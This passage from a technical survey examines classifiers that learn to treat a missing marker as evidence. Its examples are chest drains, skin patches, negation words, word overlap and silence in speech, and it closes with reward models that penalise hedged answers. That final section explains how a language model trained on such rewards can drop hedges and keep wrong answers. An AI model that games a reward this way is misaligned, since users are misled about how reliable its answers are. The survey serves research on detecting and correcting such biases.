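Such an edit is difficult because the editing model can have the same bias as the classifier. When the researchers asked LANCE, an earlier method without masks, to remove a pneumothorax, it sometimes removed the drain too. A method with this bias might also remove the pneumothorax when asked to erase a drain, and the classifier's score would then rightly fall. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edit can make the requested change but also alter another finding or move a device. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal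 and Generation* (2023) presents a method designed for this kind of change, which can add a marker such as a pacemaker to an X-ray while keeping the rest close to the original.

### How far the score falls without a drain

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) measured the effect of a missing drain on the score without editing any images. They trained classifiers on data in which 75% of the images with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without a pneumothorax had none. They tested the classifiers on a set in which half of the images with a drain and half of those without one had a pneumothorax. A drain carries no information about disease in this test set, so a model that ignored drains should give scores that match the actual rate of disease in both groups.

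But one of their classifiers, which used a pretrained medical image model called MedImageInsight, gave scores that were too low for images without drains and too high for images with them. Kina and Petersen explain this as the normal result of training, which fits the scores to the rate of disease within each group. If the two labels are equally common in the training data, that rate is 25% without a drain and 75% with one. If the lung alone suggests a 50% chance of disease, the model gives 25% when the drain is missing and 75% when it is present, so a missing drain lowers the score as much as a present one raises it.

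One would expect this if the model counted the missing drain as evidence. Subtler disease would not necessarily have this effect, because a model can give unclear images middling scores without scoring them systematically too low. The training data was deliberately biased, but the bias gave a missing drain a likelihood ratio of 3, which is no stronger than in the Munich counts.

Kina and Petersen report an AUC of 0.23 for another network, a DenseNet, when the positive images lacked drains and the negative images had them. If one positive and one negative image are paired at random, the network gives the higher score to the patient without a pneumothorax about 77% of the time. An AUC this far below 0.5 means that the drain affected the scores more than the lung did, but it does not separate the effect of a drain's presence from the effect of its absence. Most of the drain labels came from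 a detector, and Kina and Petersen kept only the images it labelled with the highest confidence. The drains in their data may therefore be easier to see than usual, and the shortcut easier to learn.

### Vision-language models and unreliable drain labels

Newer classifiers often build on models trained to match X-rays with the text of radiologists' reports. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models without further training. They measured how well each X-ray matched the phrase for a disease and how well it matched "Chest No Findings", then turned the two results into a probability. Five of the six models detected pneumothorax better when the positive cases had drains. They scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a measure suited to rare conditions, on which chance is 0 and perfection is 1. The exception, CXR-CLIP,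 had also done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another collection.

These models score an X-ray's match with "pneumothorax" and "no findings" separately, so they would allow a more direct test than a classifier with one raw score. If erasing a drain improved the match with "no findings", the model would be treating the missing drain as evidence of health. If it only worsened the match with "pneumothorax", the model would merely have lost evidence for the disease. Sourget and colleagues evaluated the combined probability, which doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

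Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the six, MedCLIP, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* They left its image network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on the activity at 17 points inside it. The classifier at the last point reached an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but it doesn't mean that MedCLIP relies less on drains.

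Pedersen and colleagues divided the negative images by drain as well as the positive ones. If they calculated each AUC within its own group, they never compared a drained patient with an undrained one. If a drain adds the same amount to every score, that addition cancels out within each group, and both AUCs stay the same however large it is. The gap between them then mainly reflects a difference in how well the model detects pneumothorax from the lungs themselves. On this interpretation, the small gap is further evidence that pneumothoraces without drains are only slightly harder to recognise, and the size of the shortcut remains unknown.

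The drain labels add more uncertainty. Hand-made labels for ChestX-ray14 cover only images with a pneumothorax, so Sourget and colleagues trained a detector on those and applied it to the rest. Pedersen and colleagues used the resulting labels. When they looked at five of the images, three labelled "no drain" contained one. The detector reports drains in 46% of the negative test images, compared with 13% in Munich, so it may also report drains that aren't there. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes another detector trained on the same hand-made labels. It found every drain in the held-out images, but the researchers warn that its labels for other images may contain errors.

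The share of treated cases is uncertain. Drains appear in 63% of the positive images in the standard test set, according to the hand-made labels, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported 80% for theirs. If they compared all positive images with the same negative ones, their overall AUC of 0.87 must be a weighted average of 0.94 (with drains) and 0.77 (without), which implies a share of about 60%. This uncertainty doesn't change the gap between the two groups, but it does change the number of patients affected.

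Wrong "no drain" labels are especially harmful to research on absence. They put patients with drains into the group meant to show what happens without one, which makes the effect of a missing drain look smaller than it is.

### Erasing and pasting coloured patches

Nauta and colleagues made both edits with a skin classifier trained on the unaltered archive. The classifier labelled a lesion malignant when its predicted probability of malignancy was above 0.4. They first covered the patches in benign test images with generated skin. The predicted probability of malignancy rose in 99.7% of these images, by 0.268 on average, and 21.1% of the images crossed the threshold.

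They then pasted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it recognises, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. To check whether the patches had hidden something important, they filled the same areas with generated skin instead. This did not cause a similar drop, so the patches themselves were responsible.

The two edits change the probabilities in the directions that the definition of an absence-based shortcut requires, but they only compare a patch with no patch. As with the drains, one also needs to know what the classifier would predict if patches carried no information. Nauta and colleagues trained a second classifier after erasing every patch, and its predictions approximate this baseline.

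| Share of images classified correctly | Trained on unaltered images | Trained after erasing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same images, patch erased | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Benign, never had a patch | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Malignant | 0.902 | 0.868 |

The original classifier wrongly called almost half of the patch-free benign lesions malignant. This seems to be mostly because those images were harder to classify, rather than because the patch was missing. The second classifier, which could not have learned about patches, recognised only 58.6% of these lesions as benign, about five percentage points more than the original. It also still did far better on the images that had once had a patch, even with the patch erased.

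The remaining five points are hard to interpret. An absence-based shortcut raises the malignancy score of every patch-free image, benign or malignant. Removing it should make the classifier better at recognising benign lesions and worse at recognising malignant ones, and both changes appear in the table. But anything else that shifted the scores towards "benign" overall would produce the same changes.

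The second classifier is not a perfectly neutral reference either. When Nauta and colleagues covered random areas of patch-free images with generated skin, its accuracy on benign lesions rose from 0.586 to 0.632 and its sensitivity fell from 0.868 to 0.793. The original classifier changed less, with sensitivity falling only from 0.902 to 0.870. The second classifier may have learned to associate traces of the editing with benign lesions, and would then rate images without those traces as slightly more malignant. The researchers considered this possibility and found little evidence for it. If the classifier did learn this association, a neutral classifier would do somewhat better than 0.586, and the missing patch would account for more than five points.

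The archive's statistics would predict a modest effect from a missing patch. With a likelihood ratio of 1.87, a missing patch can push a lesion over the threshold of 0.4 only if the lesion's final score is below about 0.55. Lesions with higher scores would count as malignant without it. A present patch, by contrast, completely rules out malignancy in the training data. The large changes in the editing tests are therefore probably due mostly to gaining or losing this strong evidence for "benign", and less to the missing patch acting as evidence for "malignant". The missing patch had a far larger effect in Hesse and colleagues' synthetic archive, where every benign training image had a patch.

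### Rulers, letters and the source of an image

Other marks in medical images may have similar effects, but there is less evidence for them. Rulers are more common in pictures of malignant lesions than of benign ones, and Nauta and colleagues found a few images in which covering the ruler's markings lowered the model's predicted probability of malignancy. A missing ruler might therefore lead a model to classify a malignant lesion as benign, which would be a more serious error than the reverse.

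A model could treat a missing letter as evidence, just as it could a missing patch. PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, contains images from two manufacturers' machines, and Pedersen and colleagues report that the images from one of them carry an "R". In their training data, that machine produced about half of all the images but only 29 of the 248 pneumothorax cases. If the other machine's images lack the letter, a missing "R" multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by about 1.8, almost as much as a missing patch does for malignancy. It is unknown whether MedCLIP uses the letter. The test set had only four positive cases from the machine that prints it, and the two machines also differ in image noise, which a model could use instead.

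The same difficulty arises whenever each label comes from a different source. In another experiment, *RadEdit* trained a classifier on COVID-19 cases from one collection and negative images from another. It was right on 99.1% of ordinary test images. *RadEdit* then erased the signs of disease from the positive images, and the classifier labelled only 5.5% of them negative, so it was relying on marks of the first collection, such as the letters that show left and right. In the training data, the absence of those marks predicted the label as well as their presence did. But images without them always had the second collection's marks, so a model could learn to classify them as negative without using the absence.

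## Text and speech: missing words, missing overlap, missing silence

The classifiers in the medical examples mostly chose between two labels. Many text classifiers choose among three or more, so one can see which label becomes more likely when a marker is missing. In *natural language inference*, for example, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). If the premise is "A man is running in a park", then "A man is outdoors" is an entailment, "A man is asleep" is a contradiction and "A man is training for a race" is neutral.

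Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI, two widely used natural language inference datasets. They wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, and a quick way to write a contradiction is to add a "not" or a "never". To measure how well such habits predict the label, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It found the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

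### When the negation word is missing

Gururangan and colleagues found "no" in 7.6% of MultiNLI contradictions and "never" in 5.0%, but they reported each word's rate only for the label it favoured. Working out what a missing word implies requires the rates for all three labels. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues counted the MultiNLI hypotheses that contain "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". The table is based on their counts.

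| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hypotheses with a negation word | 16.3% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Chance of the label, all pairs | 33.3% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| Chance of the label with a negation word | 76.1% | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Chance of the label without one | 30.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% |

A negation word is 7.4 times as common in contradictions as in entailments, so its presence is strong evidence for contradiction over entailment. Its absence is only slight evidence against contradiction, with a likelihood ratio of 1.17 for entailment over contradiction and 1.16 for neutral over contradiction. It barely helps distinguish entailment from neutral, where the ratio is 1.01.

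The effect is larger in FEVER, a dataset of claims to be checked against written evidence. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, used a longer list of negation words and found one in 34% of refuted claims, 1.3% of supported claims and 2.8% of claims without enough evidence either way. When a claim has no negation word, the chance that it is refuted drops from 23.5% to 17.1%. Supported claims are 1.50 times as likely as refuted claims to lack a negation word.

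These are facts about the data. Comparing accuracy within each label can show how models behave. Chen and colleagues report such figures for BERT models that had already been partly corrected by Just Train Twice, a method that finds the examples a first model gets wrong and gives them more weight in a second round of training.

| Correct label | Accuracy with a negation word | Accuracy without one |
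|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI: contradiction | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| MultiNLI: entailment | 79.5% | 82.6% |
| MultiNLI: neutral | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| FEVER: refuted | 93.8% | 79.9% |
| FEVER: supported | 50.5% | 94.7% |
| FEVER: not enough information | 71.5% | 82.5% |

In MultiNLI, contradictions without a negation word were no harder for the model than other pairs without one. This fits the weak likelihood ratio and suggests that the presence of a negation word makes contradictions easier, rather than its absence making them harder. In FEVER, the model did 15 percentage points worse on refuted claims without a negation word than on supported ones. The missing word may contribute to this gap, but the model may also favor the "supported" label in doubtful cases because more than half of the training claims have it.

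Research on this shortcut concentrates on the group with the lowest accuracy, which in FEVER is supported claims with a negation word. If the test data had the same proportions as the training data, the model would make about nine times as many mistakes on refuted claims without a negation word as on this small group, because two thirds of refuted claims have none. Many of those mistakes would have nothing to do with negation, but accuracy on the worst group also doesn't count the ones that come from treating a missing negation word as evidence.

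### Shared words and the HANS test

Word overlap is the other well-known cue in this task, and Ravuru and Srivastava rediscovered both with an automated search. People writing an entailed sentence often shorten the premise, so entailed hypotheses tend to reuse its words. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but in 0.2% of the other pairs.

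*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) proposed that models learn a *lexical overlap heuristic*, assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The heuristic correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails it too. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI's training data that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it.

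Of those 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could keep the overlap heuristic and handle these pairs with a second rule that predicts a contradiction whenever the hypothesis lacks the premise's negation. That rule would use a missing word as evidence for a specific label. Across MultiNLI, a hypothesis without a negation word is slightly less likely to be a contradiction, so what the missing word implies depends on the premise.

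McCoy and colleagues built a set of sentence pairs called HANS to test for the heuristic. It covers the overlap heuristic and two narrower versions, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. For each of the three, they wrote ten sentence templates, five that support it and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Four models trained on MultiNLI labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly. On the non-entailed pairs, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got none right when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom.

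Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, so the test can show whether a model treats full overlap as evidence for entailment, but not whether it treats missing overlap as evidence against it.

### Does missing overlap count as "not entailed"?

Overlap comes in degrees, and a hypothesis that shares almost no words with its premise may be much stronger evidence of "not entailed" than one that only adds a word. If overlap counts as missing whenever the hypothesis has at least one new word, its absence is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.09 in favour of "not entailed" based on the SNLI figures.

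Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tested models across the whole range of word overlap. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI with two labels, combining "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailed", and tested them on SNLI. They grouped the results by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. The table gives five of their seven groups.

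| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

When the premise and hypothesis shared few words, BERT recognised only about half of the entailed pairs but almost all of the non-entailed ones. Rajaee and colleagues call this the *reverse bias*. It affects a wider range of overlap than the familiar bias towards calling every pair entailed, because the familiar bias nearly disappears once the hypothesis contains a single new word, while the reverse bias grows gradually as overlap falls.

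The models may be treating missing overlap as evidence, but the figures do not prove it. Entailments with few shared words are harder to recognize. To infer "People are outside" from "A couple sits in the grass", a model must know that a couple are people and that grass is usually outdoors. A model that couldn't make the connection might answer "not entailed" even if it ignored overlap, since two thirds of its training pairs had that label. Low-overlap pairs that are not entailed are often easy, because the sentences are about different things. The slight recovery in the bottom row also suggests that overlap is not the only influence.

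A removal test would help separate these explanations. It would swap simple synonyms for the words an entailed hypothesis shares with its premise, check that the model knows the synonyms, and measure whether the entailment score falls. Rajaee and colleagues sorted existing pairs instead of editing them, so their result is strong evidence of a lopsided error but weaker evidence of an absence-based shortcut.

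Three methods of correcting the bias raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 29.3% to between 32.6% and 62.2%. On low-overlap SNLI pairs, however, the corrected models performed much like the original ones, which testing on HANS alone would not have shown.

Newer work on language models still concentrates on high overlap. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) takes its overlap tests from HANS, with 3,000 pairs for each heuristic, so it also leaves out pairs with low overlap. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to measure similarity of meaning still struggle when two sentences share most of their words but differ in an important detail.

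*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists overlap below 20% as a feature that pushes models towards "neutral", and overlap above 80% as one that pushes them towards "entailment". If so, missing overlap favours one label over the other two, unlike a missing negation word. Models could learn the same rule from *SEA-NLI* (2026), a collection about Southeast Asian cultures, where average overlap after filtering is 0.41 for entailments, 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs. Guessing labels from overlap alone, with the lowest overlap assigned to "neutral", is right for 57% of the unfiltered pairs and 40% of a harder subset. These figures don't show whether models trained on the data learn to use overlap this way.

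### Planted words and unanswerable questions

None of these text studies planted a marker, so their results also depend on whatever else tends to occur with negation words or low overlap. In a controlled study, researchers would insert a meaningless token into training pairs at chosen rates, putting it in most entailments and contradictions but few neutral pairs, so that its absence predicted "neutral." They would then test the model on entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs without the token. If the model labeled all three kinds "neutral," it would have learned an absence-based shortcut. Hesse and colleagues did the equivalent for images with their synthetic skin archive.

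Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) report in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* that models can answer some questions by using only the question's first few words to find something of the right type in the paragraph. If a test includes unanswerable questions, a model could also learn that a "when" question has no answer if the paragraph contains no date. That would usually be sound reasoning, because a paragraph without a date or time rarely says when something happened. The model would be taking a shortcut if it assumed that any date in the paragraph must be the answer.

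Negation is a better candidate for a marker whose absence models treat as evidence. Ho and colleagues describe an attack that adds negation to answerable questions to make models call them unanswerable. If the models learned this from training data in which negation often accompanied unanswerable questions, they may also have learned that a question without negation probably has an answer. The attack does not test this, because it only adds negation. There is therefore still little direct evidence from text that a missing marker drives a prediction.

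### Missing silence in fake-speech detection

In speech, the marker can be silence at the beginning or end of a recording. Although silence is an absence of sound, it takes up measurable time and usually contains faint background noise, so a recording can have or lack it like any other marker.

ASVspoof 2019 is a standard collection for training detectors of fake speech. All the experiments below use its "logical access" part, which contains genuine recordings and fakes of two main kinds. Text-to-speech systems generate a voice from written text, and voice conversion systems make a real recording sound like someone else. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that the genuine recordings have much longer silences at both ends than many of the fakes. They attribute this to text-to-speech systems, whose developers usually trim silence from the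 training data.

The usual measure is the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects the same share of genuine recordings as it accepts of fake ones. Guessing gives 50%. Müller and colleagues trained a small network on only the length of the silence at the start of each recording, and it reached an equal error rate of 15.1%.

They then trained three larger networks on the audio itself. The networks' error rates were between 5.9% and 8.3% with the silence left in, and between 26.3% and 27.3% with it trimmed from the training and test recordings. The networks therefore did worse using the speech than the small network had done using the length of the silence. Giving them the length of the silence as an extra input did not improve them, presumably because they could already measure it. In another experiment, the error rate of a network trained on untrimmed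 recordings rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when Müller and colleagues trimmed only the test recordings.

Another detector, RawNet2, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% after training on trimmed audio. These figures are harder to interpret because, as Elabid and Arar (2026) point out in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, the description doesn't make clear whether the test audio was trimmed too.

Silence can be legitimate evidence. Müller and colleagues note that real silence contains traces of the room and microphone that a speech generator may fail to imitate. Only the difference in the length of the silence is an accident of how the dataset was made.

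### Retraining without silence

In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) removed all silence, including pauses between words, and tested three detectors with and without retraining. The table gives equal error rates on the evaluation recordings, most of which come from speech generators not included in the training data.

| Detector | Silence kept throughout | Removed only in testing | Removed in training and testing |
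|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.1% | 25.5% | 20.1% |
| LCNN | 6.8% | 28.7% | 26.4% |
| AASIST | 1.6% | 23.8% | 21.0% |

Retraining recovered little performance on recordings from new generators. It helped much more on recordings from generators in the training data, where AASIST's error fell from 5.5% to 1.3%. So without silence, the detectors could still learn the flaws of generators they were trained on, but they often failed to detect those of new ones.

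The usefulness of silence as a cue also depends on the type of fake. Genuine recordings are about 40% silence on average. Most text-to-speech fakes have much less, whereas voice conversion keeps the pauses of the original recording. The share of silence alone separates one text-to-speech system, A10, from genuine speech with an error rate of 0.4%, but it does little better than guessing for the voice conversion systems. Removing silence therefore harmed detection of A10 most. SENet's error for that system rose from 0.4% to 44.1%, and retraining reduced it only to 35.0%.

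An equal error rate cannot show whether a detector treats missing silence as a sign of a fake because, like an AUC, it stays the same when every score rises by the same amount. Testing for this requires keeping the threshold fixed and measuring errors on genuine and fake speech separately. Zhang and colleagues did this for the AASIST detector and the A10 spoofing attack. When they removed silence from the test recordings, the detector trained with silence rejected more genuine speech, while the retrained detector accepted more fakes. They conclude that detectors trained on unprocessed speech tend to classify speech without silence as fake.

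This comparison addresses whether a model treats a missing marker as evidence or merely loses a helpful cue, which the chest X-rays left open. The retrained detector approximates what one would predict from the speech alone. The original detector rated the same silence-free recordings as more suspicious, so it was treating the missing silence as evidence. The comparison is imperfect because two separately trained detectors may score on different scales.

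Zhang and colleagues also made the opposite edit and found that adding silence to the beginning and end of fake recordings can make a detector accept them as genuine. Together, the results of the two edits meet both parts of the definition of an absence-based shortcut for "fake". Because there are only two labels, the same behaviour can equally be described as a presence-based shortcut for "genuine".

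### What trimming can isolate

Trimming silence from the ends of a recording leaves the speech in between unchanged, so researchers can trim thousands of recordings, for training as well as testing, without adding anything that a detector could mistake for a sign of editing. By contrast, erasing a chest drain from an image requires an editing model to generate the lung behind it, and removing a negation word usually changes the sentence's meaning. Removing pauses within a recording also alters the speech, because it joins pieces that were apart. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these joins explain why LCNN had trouble with two voice conversion systems after retraining.

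Elabid and Arar used trimming to test every combination of training and test audio. They trained a small classifier on the output of each of the 12 layers of WavLM Base, a network already trained on ordinary speech. They did not train WavLM Base itself any further. The table gives the equal error rates for one version of the classifier on layer 4.

| | Tested on untrimmed audio | Tested on trimmed audio |
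|---|---|---|
| Trained on untrimmed audio | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Trained on trimmed audio | 5.4% | 6.0% |

The bottom row is a control, because the second classifier had no chance to learn about the silence. Trimming the test audio lowered its score by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the first classifier, so nearly all of the first classifier's drop must come from what it had learned about the silence. Across layers, the first classifier's drop ranged from 6.3 points at layer 4 to 19.9 points. In a further analysis, the length of the opening silence could be estimated about equally well from any layer, so choosing a different layer would not have avoided the cue.

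Trimming is inexact because someone has to decide what counts as silence. Elabid and Arar first removed everything at the ends that was at least 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part. Under a looser definition of silence, the typical genuine recording still had 0.16 seconds of near-silence at the start, compared with 0.03 seconds for fakes. A classifier given only such leftovers had an error rate of about 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The strictest setting, 15 decibels, removed more than half of the typical genuine recording, probably including some quiet speech. But damage to the speech should hurt both classifiers, and the difference between their losses grew from 5.7 to 11.2 points under the strictest setting. The milder setting therefore probably left part of the shortcut in place.

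Elabid and Arar also tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures, where the cue is reversed. The typical genuine recording there has no silence at the start, and the typical fake has 0.24 seconds. Trimming the test audio at 40 decibels changed the error of the classifiers trained on untrimmed audio by at most 1.1 points at any layer, although a detector that treats missing silence as a sign of a fake should do badly on these recordings and improve once trimming removes the difference. Training on trimmed audio helped more at three of the layers, lowering the error by 2.5 to 5.4 points even on untrimmed test recordings. At those layers, the shortcut may have done harm mainly because the classifiers learned less about the speech itself.

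## Reward models: when leaving something out scores higher

A *reward model* that relies on a missing marker can pass the fault on to another model, whereas a classifier's fault affects only its own answers. The reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to pick the best of several responses. If responses score higher without a certain phrase, a language model trained on those scores can learn to leave the phrase out.

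To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score r. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a rater chose over the other. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give the standard formula for this training, the Bradley–Terry loss:

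−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that the chosen response is preferred. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

### Why a penalty and a bonus are the same

Let h be 1 if a response contains a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the part of the score that depends on everything else. One reward model deducts c points for a hedge, and another adds c points when there is none:

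r₁ = q − ch

r₂ = q + c(1 − h) = q − ch + c

The second score is always c points higher. The extra c cancels when the loss subtracts one response's score from the other's, so both models have the same loss on every pair and rank all responses alike. More generally, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons determine a reward only up to an amount that depends on the prompt alone. A reward model has one score with no fixed zero, so "a hedge makes a response worse" and "a missing hedge makes it better" describe the same shortcut.

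Training treats the two descriptions alike too, which was not true of logistic regression on single examples. If r = b + wx, where x is 1 when the marker is present, each step of gradient descent makes these changes:

change in b = 0

change in w = η(1 − p)(x_chosen − x_rejected)

Here p is the model's probability that the chosen response wins. Coding a missing marker, rather than a present one, as 1 reverses the sign of w and changes nothing else. The bias b, which held the evidence from a missing patch in the skin example, never changes.

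The model therefore learns about a marker only from pairs in which exactly one response has it. In these pairs, each response with the marker is matched with one without it, so the marker's presence and absence are equally strong evidence, unlike the presence and absence of a patch in the skin archive.

### Why a phrase is easy to drop

When developers train a language model on the scores, they usually reward high scores but penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. Lamparth and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and rescales the results to sum to one. Adding a constant c to every score doesn't change this model, but deducting c for a hedge multiplies the odds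 of the unhedged version against the hedged one by e^(c/β). In one of their experiments β was 0.02, so a deduction of only 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 148, although real training stops well before it reaches this solution.

Suppose the starting model uses some phrase in 5% of its responses. Never using it adds a drift penalty of 0.05β, because −ln 0.95 is 0.05, whereas always using it adds a penalty of 3.0β. If the phrase lowers the score by c, dropping it everywhere raises the average score by 0.05c. If it raises the score by c, adding it everywhere raises the average by 0.95c. Dropping the phrase therefore gives a net gain once c exceeds about 1.03β, but adding it does so only once c exceeds about 3.15β. The two thresholds are equal for a phrase in half of all responses, and for a very common phrase, adding it has the lower threshold.

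When β is as small as 0.02, either change easily yields a net gain, so it matters more which responses the model produces during training, since it learns from those. In this example 95% of them already lack the phrase, so training has plenty of unhedged responses to reinforce, but it can't reinforce a phrase that the model never produces. Dropping a hedge is also much easier than getting the answer right, which may require knowledge the model lacks.

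### Hedged answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for a bias against uncertainty. Four were close to the state of the art, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa. The researchers took questions from four datasets and worded each answer once directly ("The answer is …") and once with the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Since the answer stayed the same, only the wording could change the score.

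They also set out how a good reward model should rank the four combinations, provided that it is capable of the task. With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, the ranking is

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

A direct correct answer comes first and a direct wrong answer comes last. The middle two columns of the table show results for parts of this ranking on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The last column shows the average drop, across the four datasets, in how often each model picked the correct answer over a direct wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.

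| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 |

All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and on MMLU three of the five models scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged correct one more than half the time. Fein and colleagues almost eliminated the accuracy loss with null-space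 projection, which removes a chosen direction from the model's internal activity.

The bias against hedges was known before these newer models existed. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested the same DeBERTa model on questions about capital cities, using 30 common ways of expressing certainty or doubt. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain" scored 0.82, and hedges scored −1.86. Hedges scored 5.89 points below plain statements, and expressions of certainty scored 3.21 points below them. More than half of the deduction for hedging may therefore come from adding any such wording, rather than from expressing doubt. Fein and colleagues compared hedged openings only with direct ones, so their results may include the same effect.

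To find where the bias came from, Zhou and colleagues examined the preference data used to train the DeBERTa model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The raters did not prefer confident language in general, since expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%).

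These differences are small. If a hedge were the only cue, a preference of this size would justify a deduction of 0.1 to 0.2 points. A gap of 5.89 points means the model gives the plain answer a 99.7% chance of being preferred. The raters' dislike of hedges may explain the direction of the bias but doesn't obviously explain its size. The reward model may have combined hedging with other features of poor answers, or the deduction may be unusually large for short factual questions, where a hedge makes up most of the response.

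### Is a penalty on hedging spurious?

One could defend the penalty by noting that a reward model is meant to predict what raters prefer, and raters slightly prefer answers without hedges. Hedges can also be useful evidence of error. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their certainty on four-option questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that hedged. A reward model that can't detect whether an answer is correct would do better by scoring the confident one higher.

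However, that correlation is unlikely to hold once a language model is trained on the reward. The model can delete the hedge and keep the wrong answer, and a missing hedge then no longer indicates that the answer is right. Some definitions of a spurious cue require this instability.

The ranking from Fein and colleagues distinguishes a reasonable preference for directness from a shortcut. Suppose a reward model deducts a fixed amount c for every hedge and otherwise scores a correct answer q_C and a wrong one q_I, with q_C higher. It correctly ranks the direct correct answer above the hedged correct one, but it also ranks the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, however small c is. If c is larger than q_C − q_I, it even ranks a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. A fixed deduction can satisfy the whole ranking only if c is zero, so a model that rewards directness in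 the right places has to make the effect of a hedge depend on whether the answer is correct.

So hedging is relevant to an answer's quality, unlike a coloured patch in a diagnosis. The shortcut is to treat a missing hedge as a good sign regardless of the answer, and the newer models came close to doing this. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a correct MMLU answer higher 99.7% of the time on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time on questions where it didn't. For the AllenAI model, the figures were 95.8% and 82.3%, so its preference depended somewhat more on whether it could rank the plain answers correctly.

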